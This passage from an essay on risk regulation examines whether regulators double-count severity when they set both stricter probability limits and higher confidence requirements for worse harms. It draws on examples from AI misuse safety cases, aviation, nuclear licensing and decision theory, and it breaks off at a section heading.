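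Once someone has estimated q, the regulator can use this to decide whether to refuse the model that could help attack a city's water supply. Suppose the developer claims the risk is half the limit of 1 in 100,000, and the regulator is 99% confident in that claim. If a false claim would mean a risk of 1 in 10,000, the overall probability is about 1 in 170,000. The model is comfortably within the limit, and refusing it for falling short of 99.9% confidence would count the same thousand deaths twice. If a false claim would mean a risk of 1 in 100, the overall probability is about 1 in 9,500, more than ten times the limit, and the regulator is right to refuse.

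Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the safety case could be wrong. An operator who estimates gas leaks from years of records on similar valves might be wrong by a factor of ten whether the tank holds enough gas to kill ten people or a thousand, so the required confidence can stay the same in both cases.

It's different when a low figure comes from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attacks, and they fail independently, an attack gets past both once in 10,000 times. A third safeguard of the same kind lowers this to one in a million. But if an attacker finds a single trick that defeats all the safeguards, the probability is at least 1 in 100 in both cases, so the claim was wrong by a factor of at least 100 with two safeguards and at least 10,000 with three. Developers will often add safeguards in this way to meet a lower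 limit, so their claims could be wrong by larger factors for more severe harms. This seems the more realistic assumption for AI models, because attackers actively try to defeat their safeguards.

There is little evidence on how wrong safety claims tend to be. Bishop and colleagues (2024) observe that carefully demonstrated claims "seem usually not to be very dangerously wrong", but they also want companies and regulators to study how often claims have failed and by how much. The size of these errors could greatly affect how confident we must be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that we might be sure a claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they consider this harder to defend than their worst case. In their example of a 1 in 1,000 target and a claim of 1 in 10,000, being sure of this would reduce the required confidence from 99.91% to about 91%.

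### Ways to meet the requirement

A developer can therefore make up for doubt about a claim by showing that the system would still be fairly safe if the claim were false. Strigini calls this a backup claim. An airliner's manufacturer might argue that the probability of an accident is 1 in 10 million per flight, and that even if this is wrong, other facts about the aircraft keep it below 1 in 10,000. If the regulator is 90% confident in the main claim and certain of the backup, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower than in the original example. With the same confidence in the main claim, but a 1% chance that the backup is also false if the main claim is, and a 1 in 100 probability of an accident if both are false, the overall probability is still only about 1 in 50,000.

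Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, find that evidence for even a modest level of safety can improve the bound in this way while a system is new. Ord and colleagues suggest adding independent arguments for the same conclusion, which would lose its support only if all of them were flawed. Their condition for an acceptable risk, which they applied to the Large Hadron Collider, allows both approaches. The chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be no higher than the number of deaths the regulator will tolerate on average, divided by the number of people the disaster would kill. As the possible death toll rises, this product must fall, but the developer can lower it by reducing either probability.

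These alternatives are valuable because very high confidence is hard to establish. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case on cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. They needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the whole part. By the same method, 99.95% confidence in the whole part would require about 99.993% in each component.

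The result also depends on how the components fit together. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence support a conclusion. If all three have to be true and their doubts are added up, confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 55%. If each claim independently supports the conclusion, confidence is 99.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts as a general method, because the results are too conservative and hardly reflect the structure of the argument. A regulator who demands 99.95% confidence should therefore also say how the developer is to calculate it.

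Worse harms call for more evidence even if the required confidence stays the same, because the limit on their probability is lower. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues gives the example of a system that runs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the tests represent real use and would reveal any failure, this supports 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting the same confidence in a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 tests without a failure. People are right to want much stronger evidence when a disaster is possible, but the lower limit already requires a hundred times as much testing at 99% confidence. Raising the required confidence as well needs a further reason, such as the chance that, if the claim is false, the true probability exceeds the limit by a larger factor.

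### What does the regulator compare with the limit?

If the regulator compares the limit with the overall probability of harm, the limit fixes the required confidence. The regulator can still publish a confidence level for each degree of severity as a practical guide, which does no harm if the level matches what the limit requires. Demanding more confidence than this needs a separate justification. Doubt about the claim cannot be that justification, because the overall probability already includes it. For such a regulator, Barrett and colleagues' rule that more safety-critical systems need more confidence does not hold in general, but it does hold when a false claim could be wrong by a larger factor at lower limits.

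Many regulators instead compare the limit with a best estimate, or accept a claim and then treat it as true. In those cases, a requirement for confidence accounts for doubt that has not yet been counted. Even in the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, it was unclear to Bishop and colleagues (2011) whether being "sufficiently confident" in a figure meant treating it as true. In the slides for their 2024 paper, Bishop and colleagues suggest several reasons why regulators treat accepted claims as true: it is simpler, there are commercial and political pressures, and people who accept that a safe system has a low probability of accidents are often uneasy about being unsure of that probability.

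AI safety cases can leave the same gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft trial case for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The case aimed to show that the probability of unacceptable harm over three months was below 1 in 10,000. One of the open defects listed in the paper is that nobody had assessed the confidence in this claim. If there were a 95% chance that the argument was right and the probability of harm was half the target, and a 5% chance that the argument was wrong and the probability was 1 in 100, the overall probability would be about 1 in 1,800, more than five times the target.

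A regulator who relies on claims like this one has good reason to require a minimum level of confidence in them, and often a higher one for more severe harms. Together, the risk limit and the required confidence can then act as a single limit on the overall probability, so severity counts only once. Before setting the required confidence, the regulator should check whether the analyst has already raised the estimate to allow for uncertainty, since otherwise the same doubt could count twice. The formula also limits how much confidence the regulator can justify requiring on these grounds. For an attack that could kill a thousand people, when the claimed risk is half the limit and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the claim were false, 99.95% confidence is enough. Neither the thousand deaths nor the doubt about the claim can justify requiring 99.999% instead.

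## Why do other safety-critical industries demand stronger evidence for worse accidents?

Engineers in several industries were setting lower risk limits and demanding stronger evidence for worse accidents long before anyone asked whether to do so for AI. Few of them calculate an overall probability of harm, so the demand for stronger evidence might account for doubt that the risk limit leaves out. The more specific reason they usually give is that they can measure how often parts wear out but not how often a design turns out to be wrong.

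### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It divides these functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, each level is a range for the probability that the function fails when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed |
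|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The level also affects how engineers should develop the function. For software, the standard recommends more techniques at higher levels, and recommends them more strongly. For instance, writing a mathematical specification of what the software must do gets the strongest recommendation only at level 4.

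Severity isn't counted twice here, because it affects the development methods only through the valve's permitted failure probability. Suppose a pressure surge happens once a year at one plant and would kill 20 people if the valve stayed open. Under HSE's line, such an accident is tolerable at most once in 2,000 years, so the valve may fail in one in 2,000 surges, which is level 3. At a second plant, a surge would kill 2,000 people but happens only once a century. The limit there is once in 200,000 years, so the valve may again fail in one in 2,000 surges. Both plants need level 3 and the same development methods, although an accident at the second would kill a hundred times as many people.

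It is less clear how sure an assessor must be that a function has reached its level. Bishop and colleagues point out that the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 requires more extensive evidence at higher levels, but doesn't specify how much confidence that evidence should provide. Informally, people seem to expect more confidence at higher levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers use the levels to describe both a failure probability and their confidence in it.

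The expectation is reasonable if a false claim could be badly wrong. Even if an assessor is 99% sure that a function belongs in level 4, in the worst case it could fail slightly more than 1% of the time, which would only qualify it for level 1.

But using one label for two things makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a rule of thumb among assessors, who treat a system as level 1 when the evidence suggests level 2 but they are unsure of that evidence. A regulator who then demands extra confidence that the system is at level 1, because of the same uncertainty, has counted that uncertainty a second time.

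### Wear and design errors in aircraft

Civil aviation pairs the two standards more explicitly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies failures by their effects and sets a tolerated probability per flight hour for each class. A separate document, DO-178C, sets out how manufacturers should develop software at five levels of rigour, from A, the strictest, to E, which has no requirements. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists how many objectives the previous version, DO-178B, set at each level.

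| Worst effect of the failure | Tolerated probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and thought that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Assuming that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures of this kind, they divided that limit equally, which allowed each failure less than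 one occurrence in a billion hours. The top severity class now starts at two deaths, so neither standard is stricter for a crash that kills 500 people than for one that kills two.

Software whose failure would be worse must be developed more rigorously, even though the tolerated probability of that failure is already lower. The usual reason, given in Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, is that there is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate from design errors. Engineers who know how often each component fails can calculate how often the whole system will fail, but for design errors the aerospace industry relies on development processes that find and remove them. A design error is also present in every copy of the software, so if an aircraft carries three identical computers in case one breaks, all three can make the same mistake at the same moment.

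The FAA's guidance fits this answer. Its probabilities apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" causes of failure, such as worn-out parts. For complex systems, where nobody can test every possible state, the FAA recommends more rigorous development methods where a malfunction would be more severe. A worse accident is a reason to want both fewer worn-out parts and fewer design errors. If the probabilities cover only the parts, severity has not yet affected how carefully anyone must look for design errors, so basing that rigour on severity doesn't count it twice.

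Design errors have probabilities too, so the division is not a sharp one. Bishop and colleagues recall that some software experts once rejected the idea of software reliability, arguing that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them. Most now accept that the uncertainty is about when those circumstances will arise. Engineers therefore use rigour in place of a failure probability that they would use if they could measure it.

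### Why the FAA doesn't accept a number alone

The FAA wants more evidence about worse failures, even for parts whose failure rates engineers know. A manufacturer doesn't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure. For a major one, it can usually rely on a similar system's good service record. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally needs a detailed analysis, unless the system is simple and conventional or very similar to a proven one. The lower limit on how often worse failures may happen is enough to explain most of this, because it's much easier to show from flight records that something happens less than once in 100,000 hours than less than once in a billion hours.

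The FAA also says that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and designers must normally assume that any single part can fail, however low the calculated probability of failure. If a manufacturer claimed that a part fails once in 10 billion hours, which is ten times better than the limit, the FAA would still normally reject a design in which that part's failure would destroy the aircraft.

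This is stricter than the numerical limit, but it makes the safety claim easier to check. Two independent parts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculated risk is the same as for the single part, but the manufacturer can check a rate of 1 in 100,000 against experience. The two-part design relies on much weaker claims about each part, but it also assumes that no common cause will disable both, so the FAA tells analysts to look for such causes.

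### Does more rigour produce the lower failure rates?

From software level B to level A, the tolerated probability of failure falls a hundredfold, while the number of objectives in DO-178B rises from 65 to 66. Counting objectives understates the difference between the levels, because objectives vary in difficulty and people outside the development team must carry out some of them. But the small increase still illustrates what Rushby calls a conundrum. The objectives are about whether the software is correct, and nobody has explained why meeting more of them should make failures rarer by any particular factor.

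Rushby's preferred answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is that rigour makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. Perfect software can't fail in this way, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

The formula for doubt about a safety case also applies here, where the claim is that the software never fails. On this view, more rigorous development gives more confidence in that claim, and a lower risk limit requires more confidence. The risk limit and the standard of evidence are then parts of one calculation, so severity is counted once.

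Industries put different weight on the two terms, the chance that software is imperfect and the chance that it fails if it is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and typically want tests showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that careful development gives it at least a 90% chance of being perfect, tests would only need to show a failure rate of 1 in 100, and would cost much less. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on the chance that it is perfect. To meet a target of one in a billion, that chance would have to be about 99.9999999%.

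Rushby doubts that Level A achieves this. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, though the software in those aircraft had flown far less than a billion hours. Rushby therefore thought recent software might fail around once in 10 million hours, or more often. If extensive testing of whole aircraft shows that imperfect software fails less than 1 time in 1,000, Level A may provide only about a 99.99% chance that the software is perfect. This rough estimate may be unfair to the standard, because most of the failures behind it were not catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion target is for catastrophic failures.

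When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. That is good evidence that aircraft software was safe, but weaker evidence that the objectives made it safe. Rushby suggests other explanations, including thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and slow changes in design. Nearly all the known failures of flight software came from mistaken requirements, and none from programming errors, so extra checks that the code meets its requirements might prevent few failures. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, fit this pattern. The flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, but the design relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings.

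The evidence for IEC 61508 looks no better. Bloomfield and colleagues note that inferring a system's safety integrity level from its compliance with a standard hasn't been validated, and that IEC 61508 leaves out some relevant factors, such as software size. They suggest that an argument based on compliance might justify only a claim more than one level below the developer's target.

DO-178C also does not explain why its objectives are enough. Its stated purpose is to help produce software with a "level of confidence in safety" that meets airworthiness requirements. The document only implies the argument that its objectives achieve this, so Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed it in *Explicate '78*, a NASA project for the FAA. They found it hard to see how the evidence supports the conclusions, and observed that the argument relies heavily on a separate safety process and on sound system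 requirements.

None of this shows that aviation counts severity twice. If the extra rigour has little effect, severity has hardly counted for design errors, however much the manufacturer has spent. The objection applies more strongly to a regulator who would refuse a system solely because its developers missed an objective, since nobody can show how much meeting that objective reduces the risk.

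### Sizewell B

In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor whose software-controlled primary protection system would shut it down in an emergency. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts examined how the software had been developed, tested and analysed, but could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence.

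The reactor also had a secondary protection system, built from simpler hardware, and either system could protect the reactor alone. A review of the safety case for the whole plant found that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. Suppose, for illustration, that both systems are allowed to fail together once in 10 million demands. If they fail independently, the software could fail once in 1,000 demands and the hardware once in 10,000, or the reverse. The actual argument also covered how often different emergencies would arise and which system would respond to each.

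The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. After they licensed the reactor, engineers ran the software through many tests that represented real use, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

The review did not change how severe a reactor accident would be, and the plant as a whole still had to meet its safety requirements. The regulators licensed the reactor by relying less on the software, which had weak evidence, and more on the part with strong evidence. If they had kept a fixed requirement for the software because a reactor accident would be so bad, they would have refused to license a plant whose overall safety case they found adequate.

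The decision left no record of how sure the regulators needed to be. Bishop and colleagues also could not tell how sure the assessors were of 1 in 1,000, or how far short the case for 1 in 10,000 had fallen. They add that Sizewell's figures were modest compared with those for some railway signalling systems, which have apparently been required to fail no more than once in a trillion hours, or about 114 million years. It is hard to see how anyone could be highly confident that a system meets that requirement.

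### As confident as reasonably practicable

After the licensing, a government advisory committee set up a study group, where the idea of being "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) came up. The group's final report, published in 1998, recommended that official guidance formally recognise confidence in a risk assessment as part of what makes a safety case adequate. By 2011, regulators had still not adopted the suggestion that developers formally demonstrate their confidence. However, Britain's 2006 nuclear safety principles did require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, and called for extra measures to address any weaknesses in how the suppliers had produced it.

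ACARP would give developers a reason to gather more evidence even when a system is within its limit, much as operators must take reasonable precautions below the limit. Nobody has settled how to apply it, but a natural reading is that developers should keep testing until the cost of more tests outweighs the benefit. Suppose another month of tests has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that, if left unfixed, has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills ten people. The tests would save 0.001 lives on average, worth £1,000 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per life. If the accident would kill 1,000 people, the same tests would be worth £100,000.

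More deaths therefore justify proportionally more testing here. But if a stricter limit has already made the deadlier accident a hundred times less likely, so that the flaw would cause it only once in 10,000 times, the tests are again worth £1,000. Applied this way, ACARP would not count the same deaths twice, because the benefit of further evidence falls with the remaining risk. Regulators would count them twice if they also multiplied that benefit by a factor that rises with the death toll, as HSE's inspectors could when judging precautions.

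### Practical elimination

For the worst nuclear accidents, the term "practical elimination" combines a risk limit with a standard of evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (January 2024) covers accidents that could release a large amount of radioactivity, or release it too early for people nearby to protect themselves. If there is no reasonable way to limit the consequences of such an accident, designers must "practically eliminate" the sequence of events that would cause it. Examples include the sudden rupture of a large pressurised component and a hydrogen explosion that breaks open the containment building.

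Preferably, designers show that the sequence is physically impossible, without relying on operators or active equipment. They can rarely do this, so they usually show "with a high level of confidence" that the sequence is "extremely unlikely to arise". The IAEA does not define either phrase numerically, though individual countries may set targets for how often such releases may occur.

Whether the two conditions are distinct depends on what "extremely unlikely" refers to. If it refers to a computer model's estimate, the requirement for confidence covers the chance that the model is wrong, for example about how hydrogen burns. If it refers to the overall frequency, that frequency already includes the chance of model error. The IAEA seems to treat the two conditions as one task, because it tells analysts to account for uncertainty in their analyses so that they can have high confidence in the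 result.

The IAEA asks for more confidence about worse accidents. It asks for only an "adequate" level of confidence in the analysis of some accidents that go beyond what a plant's safety systems are mainly designed to handle but don't seriously damage the fuel. If designers are wrong about one of these accidents, further safety systems and the containment building may still prevent a large release. Practical elimination is for cases in which those defences would fail or act too late, so a false claim is much more likely to end in disaster. The higher standard would make sense even if both kinds of accident released the same amount of radioactivity, because it depends on what protection remains if the claim is false.

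The IAEA also requires more than meeting a numerical target. Designers must still analyse the engineering and consider further reasonable precautions, and they must protect the containment building even if the probability of core damage is low. They must use conservative assumptions for the accidents that a plant's safety systems are built to handle. For severe accidents, however, the IAEA recommends realistic assumptions where practicable, with checks on how much the results change if those assumptions are wrong. This makes it easier to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

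## Can a theory of rational choice justify raising both standards?

Aviation and nuclear regulators ask for stronger evidence about worse accidents mostly because their risk limits leave something out, such as design errors. A more general justification would have to work even when the limit leaves nothing out. The natural place to look for one is decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when the outcome is uncertain.

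### One condition in two wordings

The standard theory is expected utility. Someone who follows it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose that approving a system brings a benefit B whatever else happens, and a loss S if the system causes a disaster, which has an overall probability of p. Refusing the system brings neither. Approval is then the better choice when

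B − p × S > 0

which is the same as

p < B/S

If the benefit is worth 0.01 lives a year and the disaster would kill ten people, the regulator should approve the system when p is below 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would kill a thousand people, p must be below 1 in 100,000. Both limits are on HSE's line, so using that line amounts to assuming that every site's benefit is worth 0.01 lives a year. A regulator who thinks a large accident does more harm than its death toll measures can include the extra harm in S.

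The probability that no disaster follows is 1 − p, so the condition can also take this form:

1 − p > 1 − B/S

The regulator must be more than 99.9% sure that no disaster will follow if ten deaths are at stake, and more than 99.999% sure if a thousand are. It can accurately describe this as tolerating a lower probability of worse disasters or as requiring more certainty that they won't happen. Both descriptions state the same condition, so any system that meets one also meets the other.

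### How severity gets counted again

The figure of 99.999% is confidence that no disaster will happen, whereas a safety case requires confidence that the *probability* of a disaster is below the limit. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a regulator might reason that a model that could help kill a thousand people is safe only if the probability of an attack is below 1 in 100,000. Wrongly believing that the model is safe could lead to a thousand deaths, so the regulator decides that it must be 99.999% sure that the model is safe.

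The last step is a mistake, because a model that is "unsafe" in this sense will probably never cause an attack. If the probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000 when the safety claim is false, wrongly approving the model causes 0.1 deaths on average, not a thousand. That probability is ten times the limit, and in the earlier calculation 95% confidence was enough for a claim that could be wrong by a factor of ten. By demanding 99.999%, the regulator permits about 5,000 times less doubt than is justified by the risk of a thousand deaths.

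The regulator's reasoning would be roughly right if an unsafe model were certain to cause the attack, since wrongly approving it would then cause a thousand deaths. Otherwise, the average number of deaths from wrongly approving a model is S multiplied by the probability of harm if the claim is false. A regulator who uses S without multiplying it by that probability counts the deaths twice, once in defining "safe" and again in deciding how sure to be that the model is safe.

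### Should the stakes affect what scientists accept?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether more serious mistakes call for stronger evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should want stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level, such as 5% or 1%.

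In the drug example, Rudner's argument supports a higher standard of evidence for worse harms. The hypothesis that the drug does not contain a lethal dose is the same however many patients will take it, so severity affects only the required confidence. If the hypothesis is false, patients will probably die. A claim that the probability of an attack is below 1 in 100,000 differs in both respects. The regulator chose that figure because an attack could kill a thousand people, and even if the claim is false, probably nobody will die.

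Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor may rely on it too readily, and if the scientist rejects it, the monkeys go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each combine it with what they stand to lose.

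Jeffrey illustrated this with skating. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold. If falling in is as bad as skating is good, the expected value of trying is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and it's rational to try. If falling in were ten times as bad and the skater were still 80% sure of the ice, the expected value would be 0.8 − 2, or −1.2, and it would be rational to stay on the shore.

Armendt (2007), in *Stake-Invariant Belief*, leaves open whether beliefs should ever depend on the stakes, but points out that decisions can depend on the stakes even if beliefs don't. In his example, John doesn't bother to take an umbrella, but thinks differently about the possible storm when he learns that his sister is out in a small sailboat. He may think a storm is no more likely than before but care much more about whether it comes.

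A regulator can follow either Rudner or Jeffrey without counting severity twice. To follow Rudner, it could choose a claim that doesn't depend on severity, such as "this model can't give anyone a working attack on a water supply", and require more confidence in it when more people are at risk. To follow Jeffrey, it could ask for an overall probability and compare that with B/S. The regulator counts severity twice if it combines the two approaches, using the same deaths to justify both a lower limit in the claim and a higher standard for accepting it.

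### Can anyone report a probability without weighing the stakes?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 90% probable has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for that second hypothesis to be strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

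The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, takes Rudner's side. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. If a pathologist calls too many doubtful slides healthy, dioxin looks less dangerous than it is and regulation may be too weak, while calling too many cancerous may make regulation needlessly expensive. Douglas argues that the pathologist has to consider which mistake is worse, so the stakes affect the data before anyone calculates a risk.

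Jeffrey's followers would tell the pathologist to report the doubt. If 10 slides in 100 clearly show tumours and another 10 each have an even chance of showing them, the expected number is 15. Douglas replies that scientists often can't quantify such doubts. Studies of disease, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for a rare cancer called soft-tissue sarcoma, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Even when scientists have a figure, they must still make a value judgment about whether it is accurate enough.

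In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) answers this last point by arguing that assessors don't have to accept any one figure for a probability, because they can average their doubt about it into the probability itself, as they do when they calculate the overall probability of harm. MacGillivray recommends that assessors use several models, vary the uncertain figures to see how much the results change, and leave the stakes to a separate, explicit analysis of the decision.

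This answer seems good when assessors can estimate their doubts, but it doesn't give them a way to estimate the error rate of death certificates. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but maintains that scientists who advise on policy still have to make value judgments for practical reasons.

If Douglas is right about what scientists do, regulators can also count severity twice in another way. Suppose the pathologist calls all ten doubtful slides cancerous because cancer is so serious, and reports 20 tumours instead of 15. If a regulator compares this result with a limit that is already strict for the same reason, severity has been counted twice before anyone has set a required confidence. Regulators should therefore ask whether the people who produced an estimate leaned towards caution, and by how much.

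### When nobody can justify a single probability

The best case for two adjustments arises when nobody can justify a single overall probability, a situation MacGillivray's answer doesn't cover. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. A "known" urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. An "unknown" urn also contains 100 balls, in an unstated mix of black and red. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn at random.

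People tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability can explain this preference. Anyone who thinks black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn must think red has more than a 50% chance, and should be keen to bet on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across that set. If the unknown urn could contain any mixture, a bet on it has a lowest expected value of zero, compared with $50 for the known urn. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following this worst-case rule. One condition is aversion to uncertainty, which means that if two bets are equally attractive, a coin toss between them is at least as attractive as either. Tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives you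 a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever is in it.

The worst-case rule uses the same set of probabilities whether the prize is $1 or $1 billion. The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed that the set should depend on the stakes. In *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013), the higher the stakes, the more confidence you need in a belief before it can play a role in the decision. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) represents this with ranges of probabilities that fit inside one another. You might be fairly confident that the chance of drawing black is between 25% and 75%, but fully confident only that it's between 0% and 100%. You could use the narrower range, or even a single probability, for a $1 bet, and the widest range for a $1 billion bet.

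In Hill's theory, confidence only ranks beliefs by how sure someone is of them. It is not a probability, so it gives no weights for averaging the ranges into one overall figure.

### The two theories applied to one example

Imagine two AI models. One could help secure a town's water supply, saving one life on average, but might enable an attack that kills 100 people. The other could help secure a city's water supply, saving 10 lives on average, but might enable an attack that kills 1,000. B/S is 1 in 100 for both. The evidence is also the same for both models. Experts are fairly confident that the probability of an attack is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200, and very confident that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50.

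| Probability of an attack | Net lives saved, town model | Net lives saved, city model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 in 50 | −1 | −10 |

Under expected utility theory, the regulator should make the same decision about both models, whatever single probability it uses. If the experts thought there was a 90% chance that the figure was 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it was 1 in 50, the overall probability would be about 1 in 345, and the regulator should approve both.

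Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also treats the models alike if the regulator uses the same range for both. Both pass with the narrower range, where the worst case is 1 in 200, and both fail with the wider range, where it is 1 in 50.

Under Hill's theory, the regulator can use the narrower range for the town and the wider one for the city, where more lives are at stake. It then approves the town model and refuses the city model. This is a second adjustment, because the thousand deaths have already affected the net lives saved and now also determine how much confidence a belief needs before the regulator may use it.

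### Is the extra caution reasonable?

Judging everything by the worst case can be far too cautious. Jeffrey made this objection to a similar rule by the statistician Abraham Wald, which in effect treats nature as an intelligent opponent trying to hurt us. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but thought nobody had explained when. Hill's explanation is that caution is wise when the stakes are too high for the confidence you have.

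Deciding which probabilities belong in the range is also hard. Even if a million draws from an urn have turned up both black and white balls, the evidence strictly rules out only the mixtures with no black balls or no white ones. Somebody has to narrow the range further, and how far they narrow it may depend on their caution as well as the evidence. An expert who puts the top of the range at 1 in 50 may know of a specific weakness in the model's safeguards, or may just be worried about a thousand deaths. If the expert chose that figure out of worry, a regulator who then judges the model by the top of the range counts those deaths again. Hill's theory at least separates these jobs, with experts ranking beliefs by confidence and policymakers choosing how much confidence a decision needs.

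Hill's theory has a problem with decisions that can be divided. A regulator that uses it to consider ten town models one at a time would approve all ten, although together they have the same average benefit and the same average number of deaths as the city model the regulator refuses. The regulator could consider the ten models together, but it would then need a rule for what counts as one decision, much as regulators that use F-N curves need one for what counts as one site. Critics also argue that theories like Hill's go wrong when people make decisions in sequence. Hill responds that expected utility's problems with severe uncertainty matter more.

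A lack of confidence also doesn't always mean that the regulator should refuse. In the version of the theory in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), someone whose confidence is too low for the stakes has no settled preference. Approving the city model is better than refusing it if the risk is 1 in 10,000 and worse if the risk is 1 in 50, so under this version neither choice is better across the whole wide range, and the regulator needs a further rule to decide. The worst-case rule is one possibility. It favours refusal here partly because the example assumes that refusing carries no risk. If people might die because the city's water supply stayed insecure, the regulator would also need to be confident in its estimate of those deaths.

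Hill's main argument for the theory is that our beliefs should suit the task, just as a medium-sized hammer suits a bookcase and a wrecking ball suits a building. It seems irresponsible to rely on a hunch when many lives are at stake, but we can explain that reasonable intuition without the theory. As Armendt points out, we usually put more time and effort into weighty decisions. Someone who maximizes expected utility would also investigate a hunch before risking a thousand lives on it, because further evidence is more valuable when more lives depend on the decision. The intuition may therefore be about when to stop investigating rather than how to decide once no more evidence is available.

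Hill shows that the extra caution is consistent. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black ones and at least 20 white ones. You might pay at most $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but much more than ten cents for a bet that pays $1. Philosophers often test beliefs by asking whether a bookmaker could sell someone a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Hill proves that no one who follows the theory would buy such a set. A regulator who is unwilling to stake many lives on a shaky estimate may therefore raise both standards, though rationality doesn't require it. The regulator should present that unwillingness as a value judgment. This justification doesn't cover any doubt that the analyst has already averaged into the overall probability.

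### Is "Big Bang, Low Bar" one adjustment or two?

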